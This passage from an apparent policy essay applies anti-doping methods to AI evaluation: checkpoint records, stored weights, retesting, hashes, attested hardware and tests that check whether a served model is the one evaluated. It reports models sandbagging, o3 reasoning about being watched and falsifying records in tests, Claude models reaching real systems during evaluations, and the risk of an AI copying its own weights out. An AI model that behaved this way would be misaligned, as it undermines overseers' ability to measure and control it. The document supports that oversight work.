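- how often it cheats or deceives when a test gives it the chance;
- how often its written reasoning mentions being tested.

Comparing a model's programming and hacking scores could work like the OFF-score. If programming scores rise from one checkpoint to the next while hacking scores fall, the model may be refusing or sandbagging.

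Test conditions would have to stay as constant as they do for a blood sample. Each checkpoint would get the same instructions, tools, number of attempts and token budget, with the same safeguards turned off. Early checkpoints have not yet learned to follow instructions, so they may fail a question only because of its format. Tests for that stage should ask the model to complete a text rather than follow an instruction.

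The developer would also keep a log of what it changed between checkpoints, such as new training data or further safety training. Athletes report time at altitude and illness when they give a sample, before anyone knows the result. A developer should likewise file each log entry before the evaluator runs the tests, because almost any surprising score is easy to explain afterwards.

The passport's formula for setting limits assumes a stable average, so it would need a large change for models: the evaluator would predict the next score from the trend. Suppose a model solves 40%, 43%, 46%, 49% and 52% of 200 hacking tasks at five successive checkpoints. A straight line predicts 55% at the sixth. The 99% range, which allows for chance and for uncertainty about the line, runs from about 42% to 68%, so the evaluator would not flag a score of 45%. With 1,000 tasks, the range would narrow to between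 49% and 61%, and a score of 45% would be a reason to ask questions.

Chance flags would be common here too. Fifty markers on 40 checkpoints give 2,000 results, of which about 20 would fall outside a 99% range by chance. But evaluators can test the same checkpoint again. If they counted only flags that a second, independent run confirmed, they could expect 0.2 chance flags instead of 20. Retesting would not remove errors caused by a badly designed test, because they would recur in the second run.

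### What o3's checkpoints revealed

OpenAI has looked back through the training of its model o3 in roughly this way. o3 occasionally remarked that a task looked like a test of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces these remarks through part of the reinforcement learning that improved o3's abilities, before any safety training. The share of alignment test runs with such a remark rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability.

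A routine record could have shown the change while it was happening. With 200 runs per checkpoint, a model with a true rate of 2% would make such remarks in ten or more runs less than 1% of the time. At a rate of 20.6%, it would make them in about 41. But the limits would have to be set carefully. If the rate had risen by two points at each checkpoint and the evaluator had compared each one only with the last, the first step, from four runs to about eight, would have passed. An evaluator who kept adjusting the expected rate might never have raised a flag. Small doses defeat the passport in the same way. To catch a gradual rise, the evaluator would also have to compare each checkpoint with the start of the run. Similarly, the passport also checks whether an athlete's last two to five readings are unusual as a sequence.

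OpenAI also tracked a broader category it calls metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how someone might monitor or score the model outside the task's scenario. In one test that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs late in capability training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI does not know whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its metagaming. An evaluator with access only to the released model would probably find its score reassuring, but the earlier checkpoints give a reason to investigate it.

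However, in a test where the model was told that a high score would block its release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% over the same period, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. An average across all the tests would have obscured these opposite trends.

Written reasoning is also an unreliable marker by itself. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open models. In every model, the best classifier distinguished test questions from ordinary conversation better than chance. But its score for a question hardly predicted whether the model would mention being tested (correlations were below 0.19). So if a model stops mentioning tests in its reasoning, an evaluator can't conclude that it no longer recognises them. A record should therefore include internal activity where access allows,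 but given these weak correlations, nobody yet knows how the two markers normally change together.

The model's wording can change too. As o3's training went on, it increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to whoever might be checking its work, and OpenAI needed extensive manual review to notice. An automated search with a fixed list of words would have undercounted these references. If the evaluator updates the search, the new version has to be run on the old answers too, or the record will show a jump caused only by the change in the search.

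### Change, small numbers and saturated tests

The analogy with sport is weakest where the passport relies on biology. A healthy adult's haemoglobin returns to a natural level, but a model has no such level, and a large jump may be what the developer intended. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compares two OLMo models that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The one trained for longer made roughly twice as many remarks about being tested. People would soon ignore an alarm that went off at every large change, so the record depends heavily on the developer's log and on people who can judge whether a logged cause is large enough to explain the effect.

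Models also lack a large reference population. *Statistical Discrimination of Urinary Steroid Biomarkers in the Athlete Biological Passport* used steroid measurements from 13,646 American-tested athletes, but only 3,905 of them had more than three samples. An evaluator may have ten comparable frontier models. If their scores had a standard deviation of 8, the standard deviation in the wider population could plausibly be anything from about 5.5 to 15, which is too wide a range to set a 99% limit. A thousand checkpoints from a single training run don't solve this, because they are all versions of one model.

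Even closely related models can develop differently. Heidari and colleagues gave two sizes of OLMo 3 the same 1,000 questions from an honesty test, asking each question three times. They used another model to check the answers for signs that OLMo had recognized the questions as a test.

| Training stage | Smaller model (7 billion weights) | Larger model (32 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| After initial training on text | 0.5% | 0.9% |
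| After training on example answers | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After training on preferred answers | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Both models changed sharply when they first learned from example answers, but only the larger one showed a clear rise at the last stage. An evaluator using limits based on the smaller model would have flagged the larger one for what may be an ordinary effect of size. Developers could help by letting evaluators pool results across companies, though training methods would still differ.

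Once a model solves 98% of the tasks in a fixed test, the test is saturated, and the record can show decline but little further improvement. The evaluator then needs harder tasks, but after an abrupt switch the new scores wouldn't be comparable with the old ones. Anti-doping laboratories faced a milder version of this problem when they moved to new blood analysers, which measure reticulocytes slightly differently. An evaluator could run the old and new tests side by side on several checkpoints to work out how the scores correspond. The evaluator could also include tasks that are far too hard at first, which would leave room for scores to rise as models improve.

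Puchowicz and colleagues consider adding race results to the passport, but they describe another limit. Results show what athletes did, which may be less than they could have done. Nearly every score in a model's record has the same limit. A model that underperformed at every checkpoint would produce a smooth line and no flag, just as an athlete who doped from the first sample would have a steady profile. Starting the record early makes this less likely, because a model has to understand something about tests before it can sandbag them. But the evaluator would still need other methods to find out what the model can do at its best.

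### What a flag could justify

In sport, a single flag justifies a closer look and more tests, and a charge requires three experts to agree. AI evaluators should probably claim less from a flag, since they have no accepted normal range and can usually think of several explanations for a change.

| Change in the record | Possible harmless cause | Possible worrying cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
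| Hacking score drops while programming improves | Safety training made the model refuse | Sandbagging | Test a helpful-only version, then train it further on similar tasks |
| Biology score jumps | New training data or a better method | The questions leaked into the training data | Use new questions of equal difficulty |
| Remarks about testing disappear | The model no longer considers it | The model no longer writes it down | Examine internal activity |
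| Bad behaviour peaks and then vanishes | Later training corrected it | The model learned to hide it | Vary the scenario and compare with the checkpoint at the peak |

The evaluator would first repeat the test and read the log. If the change were real and the log did not explain it, the flag should entitle the evaluator to the deeper access needed for the next check, such as permission to train the model further. The same evidence could justify a short delay to release, perhaps two weeks, if the affected ability were dangerous enough. A delay with a fixed end would stop an inconclusive inquiry from becoming a ban and give the developer a reason to keep a good log.

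A flag alone should not be grounds for stating publicly that a model sandbags or that its developer cheated. Such a statement would need direct evidence, such as a little further training immediately restoring the missing skill, and agreement among several experts independent of the developer. Even that would not show whether the developer intended the model to sandbag. Penalties would fit better where the developer had interfered with the record by withholding a checkpoint or filing a false log entry.

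## Stored samples and stored models

A long-term record can't show what the tests behind it failed to detect. If a laboratory can't detect a steroid, ten years of its results will look clean. Sports bodies therefore keep some samples so that laboratories can analyse them again when methods improve. Evaluators could likewise retest frontier models with better methods, but only if the developer had kept the weights and enough of the surrounding system to run the model as before.

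### Who keeps a sample, and for how long

The IOC has stored every sample from the summer Olympics since Athens 2004, according to *Analysis of Anti-Doping Rule Violations that have impacted medal results* (Kolliari-Turner, Lima and colleagues, 2021). Elsewhere, storage is selective. WADA's *2027 International Standard for Testing* requires each anti-doping organisation to write a strategy for keeping samples and to budget for it. Priorities include samples that a laboratory or athlete passport unit recommends keeping, samples for which a better test may become available, and samples from athletes who reached the podium, set records or did unexpectedly well.

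The sample belongs to the organisation that ordered the test, not to the athlete. Under WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021*, that organisation or WADA decides on any re-analysis, and other bodies with authority over the athlete need permission from one of them. If the owner plans to discard a sample after the first analysis, another body with authority over the athlete can ask to take it over. That body then pays for storage, further analysis and any case that results. An organisation that discards a stored sample early without re-analysing it must record why.

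According to WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process*, an early draft of the rule would have required organisations to store a sample whenever the passport unit asked. The final version says only that they "should" do so. A national agency that would rather not learn more about its own athletes can therefore still refuse to store a suspicious sample, but it must record its reasons.

Organisations had eight years to re-analyse samples collected before 2015 and have ten years for later ones, but they often wait. The IOC (2017) explained that each analysis uses up some of a limited amount of urine, so it preferred to hold samples until a new test existed or the deadline was near. It also kept its plans secret so that athletes couldn't work out which samples were at risk. Sometimes a new test arrives quickly. Six months after the 2008 Beijing Games, the IOC had all the stored blood serum tested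 for CERA, a new form of EPO. Six athletes tested positive, including two medallists.

### What the London 2012 samples revealed

Officials carried out about 5,000 tests at the London Games. The original analyses produced seven positives, according to *Institutional initiatives of the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping policies*. Re-analysis of 2,727 samples later produced 73 violations. The IOC withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46. It reallocated more than it withdrew because disqualifying a gold medallist can move each of the next three finishers up to a new medal.

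The International Testing Agency's *Re-Analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* gives figures for each sport, and the differences are large.

| Sport | Samples re-analysed | Violations | Violations per 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weightlifting | 135 | 36 | 27 |
| Athletics | 540 | 28 | 5 |
| Aquatics | 483 | 1 | 0.2 |
| All others | 1,569 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2,727 | 73 | 2.7 |

The selection depended on the doping risk in each sport and country, information from investigations, and each sample's condition. In weightlifting, the agency and the IOC between them re-analysed all but three of the available samples.

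Most of the cases depended on a test that didn't exist in 2012. The body converts steroids into substances called metabolites, and chemists discovered some that stay in the urine much longer than the ones laboratories had been looking for. Athletes had stopped taking the drugs early enough to pass the old test, but not the new one. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues studied 142 athletes caught by re-analysis of samples from Athens, Beijing and London. Steroid metabolites were present in 90% of their samples, and two steroids, dehydrochloromethyltestosterone and stanozolol, made up 79% of the substances detected.

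Smaller totals for London have also been published. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues cite 492 samples selected by 2017, the IOC gave 584 in November of that year, and the International Testing Agency mentions "more than 500" re-analyses in connection with investigations of Russian doping. The agency's figures for each sport add up to 776 re-analyses by the IOC and 1,951 by the agency, which took over in 2018. Together those make 2,727, so the smaller totals must come from earlier stages of the same programme and already be included in that figure.

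The samples selected first also led to more cases. By November 2017 the IOC had selected 584 samples and handled 49 cases, or about one for every 12 samples. The remaining 2,143 samples led to only 24 more cases, or about one for every 90, although a few of these may have started with samples selected earlier. Good targeting would produce this pattern, since the IOC began with the groups it suspected most.

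Re-analysis of samples from Rio 2016 has produced far fewer cases. The International Testing Agency (2026) reported ten positives with the work nearly complete, and most of these also came from better steroid tests. One likely reason for the lower number is that laboratories already had the long-term steroid test before Rio, so the original analyses missed less. The agency hasn't published the number of retests, so the comparison is rough. Still, re-analysis seems most useful after a large improvement in testing, however many years that takes.

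### Justice after seven years

Between 1968 and 2012, doping violations affected 134 summer Olympic medals. Officials identified 26% of those violations at the time of the Games, and re-analysis of stored samples identified 57%. Without those samples, most of the medallists known to have doped would still have their medals. But the cases found by re-analysis took an average of 6.8 years to become public.

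A case can take years more to close. The wrestler Soslan Daurov, who finished fifteenth in Rio, gave a sample there on 12 August 2016, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled against him on 18 September 2026, according to the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov*.

Athletes who move up after a rival is disqualified get back little of what they lost. One received his gold medal nine years late, from an official in an airport food court. The IOC now offers these athletes a choice of six kinds of ceremony, but nobody can return the money they might have earned in the meantime. Some critics also object that Olympic results now stay provisional for a decade.

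The evidence on whether storing samples deters doping is weak. Athletes had known about storage since 2004, and the CERA cases had shown that re-analysis could catch them, yet re-analysis still caught 28 medallists from the London Games. But there is no count of the athletes who stayed clean because of storage.

In *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior*, Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much retesting stored samples deters doping by simulating athletes who compete for prize money. By their fitted equation, storing and retesting nine samples for nine periods would lower the share of athletes who dope from about 45% to about 42%. The first few samples and periods make the most difference. The simulation assumes that tests improve with time, so longer storage was bound to catch more people. Westmattelmann and colleagues warn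 against treating the results as empirical evidence. They also cite a survey in which 146 elite athletes rated retesting as only moderately effective.

Longer storage makes punishment more certain but also slower, and an athlete about to retire has little to fear from a ban eight years later. Re-analysis is more useful while the athlete is still competing. The IOC used it to keep athletes who had doped at the Beijing and London Games out of the Rio Games, and the International Testing Agency (2023) began re-analysing the Rio samples with those of athletes likely to compete in Paris.

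### What a developer would have to keep

The stored sample for a model would be its weights. Testing doesn't use up weights as it does urine, so evaluators wouldn't need to save them for one good test. But weights alone aren't enough to reproduce the system customers used.

| What to keep | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Weights of released models and major internal checkpoints, with any helpful-only versions | Running the model, and telling inability from refusal |
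| System prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | Reproducing how the product behaved |
| Tools, and the software that lets the model use them | Repeating the original multi-step tasks |
| Safety filters, which may be separate models | Checking whether customers could have reached a dangerous ability |
| Inference settings, such as token limits and the randomness of word choice | Comparing old and new scores fairly |
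| Test transcripts, scores and scoring rules | Finding what the first evaluators missed |

To find out what a model can do at its best, an evaluator needs its weights and can use the newest tools. Finding out what a customer could have done with the product in March 2026 also requires the prompts, filters and tools from that month. Developers change these often, so they would have to keep dated versions.

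Old models may also stop working properly on new chips and software. A developer could keep a few hundred questions with the model's original answers, so that evaluators could check whether a revived model still behaved the same way. This checks for technical faults, but proving that nobody has swapped the model requires a safeguard closer to the sealed bottles used for doping samples.

Sport's rule on discarded samples would transfer easily to model checkpoints. A developer that planned to delete a checkpoint would tell its evaluators first, and they could ask the developer to keep it in storage at the evaluators' expense. If a flag in the model's long-term record remained unexplained, the developer should not delete the checkpoint until the inquiry had finished.

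### Elicitation as the new steroid test

In 2012 the steroid metabolites were already in the samples, but the laboratories couldn't find them. Saved model weights likewise stay the same while evaluators get better at bringing out what the model can do. Haggstrom notes in *On model weight preservation* that people have been discovering new abilities in models months after release since at least GPT-4 in 2023.

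Suppose a model completes a certain cyberattack in 2% of attempts with the tools available at launch. An evaluator who makes ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing only failures. If better tools raise the success rate to 20% a year later, that chance falls to 11%, even though nobody has changed the model.

Recent evaluations suggest that such gains are realistic. GPT-5.5's performance was still improving near the AI Security Institute's token limit, so a later test with a larger budget would probably show higher ability. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. If evaluators later agreed on a better scoring rule, they could apply it to the stored transcripts without running Sol again. Both evaluators did this work around the time of release, so neither case is a true re-analysis.

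Anthropic has done something close to retesting stored samples, though it looked for past behaviour rather than hidden ability. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had reached real systems (Willison, 2026). The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

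After a fourth incident came to light, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The first search resembled targeted re-analysis in sport, since Anthropic had learned what to look for from news elsewhere. It was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, and Anthropic decided where to look.

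An evaluator retesting an old model can use published questions written after the model was trained. The model can't have memorised them from its training data, as a newer model might have. The evaluator would have to switch off web search so that the model couldn't look up the answers.

Retesting a stored model also poses a difficulty that retesting urine doesn't, because further training can give the model an ability it didn't have before, while a better machine can't put a steroid into an athlete's sample. To help tell whether the training taught the skill, an evaluator could give the same training to a weaker model. If the weaker model improved just as much, the training probably taught the skill. If only the stored model improved, and after very few examples, it probably had most of the skill already.

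Retesting every old model with every new method would waste computing power. The London and Rio results suggest trying each new method on a few older models first. If their scores hardly changed, the evaluator could skip the rest.

### Promises and laws on retention

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) contains the clearest promise. The company promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its stated reasons include research on past models and the possibility that models have welfare, but not outside retesting.

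The promise doesn't cover intermediate checkpoints or old prompts, filters and settings. Anthropic also decides which internal uses count as significant. Above all, keeping weights doesn't give anyone access to them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access when a model retires. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, remained available as an exception, but The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Anthropic has made no similar commitment for future models.

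American state law mostly covers documents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets large frontier developers black out sensitive passages in their published reports. They must keep the full text for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. The law firm describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by California's SB 53 as identical to New York's. Developers must also send New York's regulator summaries of risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. An investigator in 2030 could therefore read what a developer wrote about its tests in 2027, but might have no model on which to repeat them.

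New York's Act went further as signed in December 2025. It required developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for a third party to replicate the tests, according to the National Law Review. The state amended the Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, and may have dropped this requirement. Even the original requirement covered only test records, and a third party would also need the model to replicate the tests.

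In the EU, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits companies that sign it to keep documentation on each model for ten years after release. That happens to match the limit for athletes' samples, but evaluators can't retest a model from its documentation alone. A law or contract would have to require companies to keep the model's weights and the old software used with them, and give evaluators the right to use both.

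### What a late finding can still change

Nobody can reverse a cyberattack or an outbreak the way sport can reassign a medal years later. Sport's timescale would also be far too slow for AI. OpenAI released GPT-5 less than 6.8 years after GPT-2, so a retest after that long would mostly concern models that nobody used any more.

While a model is still in service, a retest can lead to many of the same decisions as a pre-deployment evaluation. If the retest reveals a hidden ability, the developer can add safeguards, restrict who may use the model, or withdraw it. It can also examine newer models built with the same methods, which may have the same ability. Evaluators should therefore begin with models that are still in use or whose successors are about to launch, as the International Testing Agency began with athletes bound for the Paris Olympics. They might retest a few months after release,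 and again whenever elicitation improves sharply.

Developers can't recall weights that anyone can download, but a warning would still help people defend against misuse. For example, software companies could learn which kind of attack had become easier. The warning might need to leave out the details of how the evaluator obtained the result.

A retest could also prompt a search for harm that has already happened. If a model turned out to be much better at hacking than its developer had thought, the developer could search old conversations for customers who had already used it to hack. Anthropic's 30-day storage period for Claude Fable 5 prompts would be too short for a search a year later, but keeping everyone's conversations for ten years would seriously intrude on their privacy. Keeping test transcripts raises much less of a privacy problem, since they rarely contain anything personal.

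Blame should also work differently for developers than for athletes. An athlete whose stored sample from 2012 tests positive broke a rule that year, but a developer whose old model proves more dangerous than expected may have tested it honestly with the best methods of the day. If every late finding led to a penalty, developers would have a reason to delete old models as soon as they could. It would be fairer to punish them for destroying evidence or hiding results, and to treat an honest miss as a reason to correct the public safety report and improve the tests. Retesting would still have some deterrent effect, because a developer that hid a result would know that an evaluator might find it later. A late penalty can still affect a company after an athlete would have retired, though the managers who hid the result may have left.

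### Theft, escrow and storage costs

Haggstrom argues that Anthropic shouldn't have promised to keep all its weights. If a released model turned out to be extremely dangerous, for instance because it was good at designing biological weapons, he thinks keeping its weights could be "unacceptably reckless". Thieves might steal them, or an AI system might copy them out of the company.

His argument is strongest for a model that is far more dangerous than anything else available, and deleting such a model could be right. The argument is weaker for most models, because a developer that deletes an old model usually still has a newer one that is at least as capable, so the theft risk remains. An exceptionally dangerous model is also the one that investigators most need to study. A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested a compromise in which the weights are kept offline in a high-security facility,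 safety researchers examine them there, and a date is set for permanent deletion. Ten years would be too long for some models, and the evaluator and developer could agree on an earlier date once the research was finished.

Security measures can also make a stored model unusable. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said that even its own researchers couldn't use the model it had encrypted. A storage plan therefore needs a tested procedure for restoring access to the weights and a list of who can authorise it.

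If only the developer stores the weights, it could quietly delete or alter them, just as athletes could tamper with urine samples they kept at home. Escrow, in which an independent custodian holds the weights, would prevent this and would also help if the developer went bankrupt. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, points out that Anthropic's promise to preserve weights lasts only as long as the company, and suggests arranging for others to take over. But a custodian with copies from several developers would be a very attractive target for thieves.

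The developer could instead keep the encrypted weights on its own premises, with a second copy at another secure site, and give the custodian part of the key. Neither side could then decrypt the weights alone, and a thief who broke into the custodian's systems would get only part of the key. The developer could still destroy both copies, but regular inspections would reveal that they were missing.

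Storage itself is cheap. A model with two trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing one copy costs $960 a year and storing a hundred checkpoints costs $96,000. If Anthropic's 481 million transcripts averaged 100 kilobytes each, they would take up another 48 terabytes and cost less than $12,000 a year to store. High-security storage would cost several times more, but Anthropic calls preserving weights "a small and low-cost first step". For comparison, the IOC set aside up to $5 million to expand its storage and re-analysis of samples, according to the International Testing Agency (2022).

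Running old models is the main expense. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available to the public rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. But a retest needs a model for only a few days, and one set of machines could run several old models in turn. Most of the remaining expense would be paying people who still know how to make the old system work.

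## Proving which model was tested and keeping the test secret

A retest of a stored model is worth little unless the evaluator can show that it is the model the developer released. Pre-deployment evaluations have the same problem. Doping control has detailed rules for matching a urine sample to the right athlete, but the host country evaded them at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi.

### Custody of a urine sample

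Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's 2027 testing standard, the officer must have an unobstructed view of the urine leaving the athlete's body and keep the sample in sight until the athlete seals it. The athlete picks a kit with an A and a B bottle, makes sure that nobody has tampered with it, and checks the code numbers with the officer. At least 30 millilitres go into the B bottle, then at least 60 into the A bottle. The seals must reveal tampering and keep working for at least ten years, and an institution independent of the manufacturer must test them.

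The laboratory receives the code number, the sport and the athlete's declared medicines, but no document that identifies the athlete. A dishonest technician therefore shouldn't know whose sample to protect or spoil. The collecting body records where it stores each sample and who has access. If there is doubt about where a sample came from, the officer asks the athlete for another.

*The Independent Person Report* (2016) describes athletes' right to a second analysis, from the B bottle. This right protects athletes from a laboratory's mistakes, but it doesn't protect their rivals from a laboratory that reports false negatives, because an athlete who has passed has no reason to ask for one.

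### The swap at Sochi

The report was the first of two by Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor whom WADA appointed to investigate Russian doping. Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run the Sochi laboratory, described how he and others replaced athletes' urine during the Games. McLaren's team checked his account against computer files, bottles and urine. They concluded that Russia's sports ministry had directed the scheme with help from the Federal Security Service (FSB). It worked as follows:

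1. Before the Games, selected athletes supplied clean urine, which the FSB stored in freezers next to the laboratory.
2. After giving a sample at the Games, the athlete sent a sports official a photograph that showed its code number.
3. Late at night, a laboratory employee passed the athlete's A and B bottles through a hole in the wall of the secure area.
4. An FSB officer, who had entered the building as a sewer engineer, took the B bottles away and brought them back up to two hours later with the caps off.
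5. Rodchenkov's team replaced the urine with the athlete's clean urine and added salt or water to match the density on the original form.
6. They closed the bottles and returned them through the hole, and the laboratory analysed the samples as usual.

No Russian athlete tested positive at Sochi. Sports Integrity Initiative's *Press releases 22 July 2016* (2016) criticized McLaren's first report for seeming confused about whether the team had altered only the B samples. His second report describes both bottles going through the hole. The team had to alter both, because drugs in the A bottle could have caused a positive test during the Games, and drugs in the B bottle could have shown up in a later re-analysis.

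After the Games the samples went to Lausanne, beyond the host's control, which made the later investigation possible. McLaren's expert used a microscope to examine 96 B bottles from protected Olympic athletes and found scratches inside every cap. Six samples had more salt than a healthy person's urine can contain, and two had too little. Samples from two female ice hockey players contained male DNA. DNA tests could not detect the other swaps, because the replacement urine was the athlete's own, collected on an earlier day.

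Proof that someone opened a sample bottle does not establish that the athlete doped. In *Alexander Legkov vs IOC*, the Court of Arbitration for Sport considered scratches, salt and DNA as indirect evidence. It upheld the Russian skier's appeal in 2018 because there was not enough evidence against him personally.

The safeguards failed because the host controlled the laboratory. The photographs revealed which athlete each anonymous code belonged to, and hours of private access gave the host time to get past the seals. The B bottle didn't help because it was in the same building as the A bottle. Sending it abroad on the day of the test would have made the swap much harder. An AI evaluator similarly needs some evidence that the developer can't alter.

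### Different versions under one name

A frontier developer that hosts an evaluation supplies the model and runs the machines that test it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, warn that developers have an incentive to swap versions between the test and the release, because the version that sells best may not be the one that does best in an evaluation. They compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the cars' software used clues such as steering wheel position to recognise an official emissions test. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening.

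Some differences between tested and released models are already public. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 than OpenAI released, and a configuration problem kept the AI Security Institute from checking GPT-5.5's final safeguards. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, in the public ranking LMArena and released a different version for download. Meta mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but many readers thought the ranking applied to the model they could download.

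A service can also change after release while its name stays the same. In 2025, the version of Grok on X ran with altered system prompts on three occasions. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The same year, Anthropic's infrastructure had faults that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified the faults. At the worst point, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

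Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 public access points to models for such changes every hour for more than four months. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports 37 likely changes that nobody had announced. Thirty-four of these involved models with public weights, often hosted by companies that hadn't developed them, so the figures are weak evidence about frontier developers. The method also couldn't distinguish a new model from new chips or software.

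### Hashes and signed records

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. With the common SHA-256 method, four terabytes of weights become 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and no one knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, so a developer can safely give it to an evaluator.

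The evaluator would record a hash of the model file before the test and compare it with the hash of the model the developer releases. If the hashes match, the files are the same. This works especially well for stored models, because an evaluator with supervised access to the file can recompute the hash years later.

Checking a hash works less well when the developer runs the model and the evaluator sees only its answers. The developer could supply the hash of one file and produce the answers with another, just as the number on a urine bottle doesn't prove whose urine is inside. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, because developers often compress weights to save memory, which changes the hash completely but may barely affect the model's behaviour.

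The hash also leaves out the system prompt, filters, tools and settings around the weights. A signed configuration record would list them. The developer would sign the record with a private digital key and file a copy with an outside body that records the date. The signature would prove that the developer had made the record and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the record was true. Even so, it is easier to punish a developer for a precise false record than for a vague description such as "representative checkpoint". The developer would have to file a new record whenever it changed a prompt or filter, so that evaluators would know which version their results covered.

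### Attested hardware

To link the hash to the answers, the evaluator needs evidence from the machine that runs the model. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, an area with encrypted memory that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or change. In a process called attestation, the chip can sign a statement of what software is running there, using a key that nobody can extract.

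*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure based on this technology. The evaluator and a regulator first agree on the test. The developer then loads the encrypted model into the sealed area, and the evaluator loads the encrypted questions and scoring program. The machine runs the test and publishes the overall result with a signed statement containing the hashes of the model, questions and program. Customers can later receive a similar statement with each answer, confirming that the answer came from the tested model.

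Their prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 on a graphics chip. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the original on the graphics chip. Attestation can prove that the compressed copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike.

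Newer graphics chips have their own sealed areas, which are much faster. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran another 8-billion-weight model on one such chip, and its output slowed by less than 3% when it handled 64 requests at once. This slowdown looks manageable, but frontier models run on many chips together, and Schnabl and colleagues (2025) noted that the technology they considered didn't support this.

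Attestation is the strongest of these methods, but it requires trusting the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have found ways to attack sealed areas, and a developer with the machine in its own building would have plenty of time to try. Running the test on chips from several manufacturers would make a false result harder to produce, but a single compromised chip could then leak the model or the questions. An attested result also covers only the service that runs inside the sealed area, so the developer could still send customers who don't check the signed statements to another model.

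### Comparing the answers

An evaluator without access to the hardware can compare a model's answers before and after release. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem, in which the evaluator has two sets of answers and asks whether they come from the same distribution. One version of the test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. It then calculates:

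difference = agreement among old answers + agreement among new answers − 2 × agreement between old and new

Suppose that two old answers agree at 20 positions on average, and so do two new ones. The difference is zero if an old and a new answer also agree at 20 on average, and 6 if they agree at only 17. To check whether chance could explain a difference of 6, the evaluator pools the old and new answers, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recalculates the difference each time.

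This test can miss small changes. Cai and colleagues tried it on compressed versions of two models. It usually failed to detect the compression in the smaller model. When only a fifth of the larger model's answers came from the compressed version, the test flagged a change about as often as it would have for an unchanged model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on companies that resell access to well-known models, and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from OpenAI's. The paper cautions that passing the test doesn't certify that a company is serving the right model, since the test covers only the sampled answers.

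Honest differences in settings can also cause false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to allow for them. The evaluator runs the claimed model privately and measures how surprising each token of an answer is to it, meaning how improbable the model considered that token. Each answer then gets a score:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

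A setting such as temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, tends to shift all the scores together. The evaluator therefore picks the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero and counts the answers that still score above 3. If more answers score above 3 than the claimed model would normally produce, some probably came from another model.

The table shows how often this method detected a substitute that supplied 10% of the answers. The claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B, and each check used 200 requests.

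| Substitute | Short answers | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model in the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The method wrongly flagged the 26 honest services in the study at most 7% of the time. But it was least reliable when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, which is closest to the substitution that concerns evaluators of frontier models. The evaluator also needs the claimed model's weights, or at least a trustworthy way to run the model and see its word probabilities.

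### Keeping the questions secret

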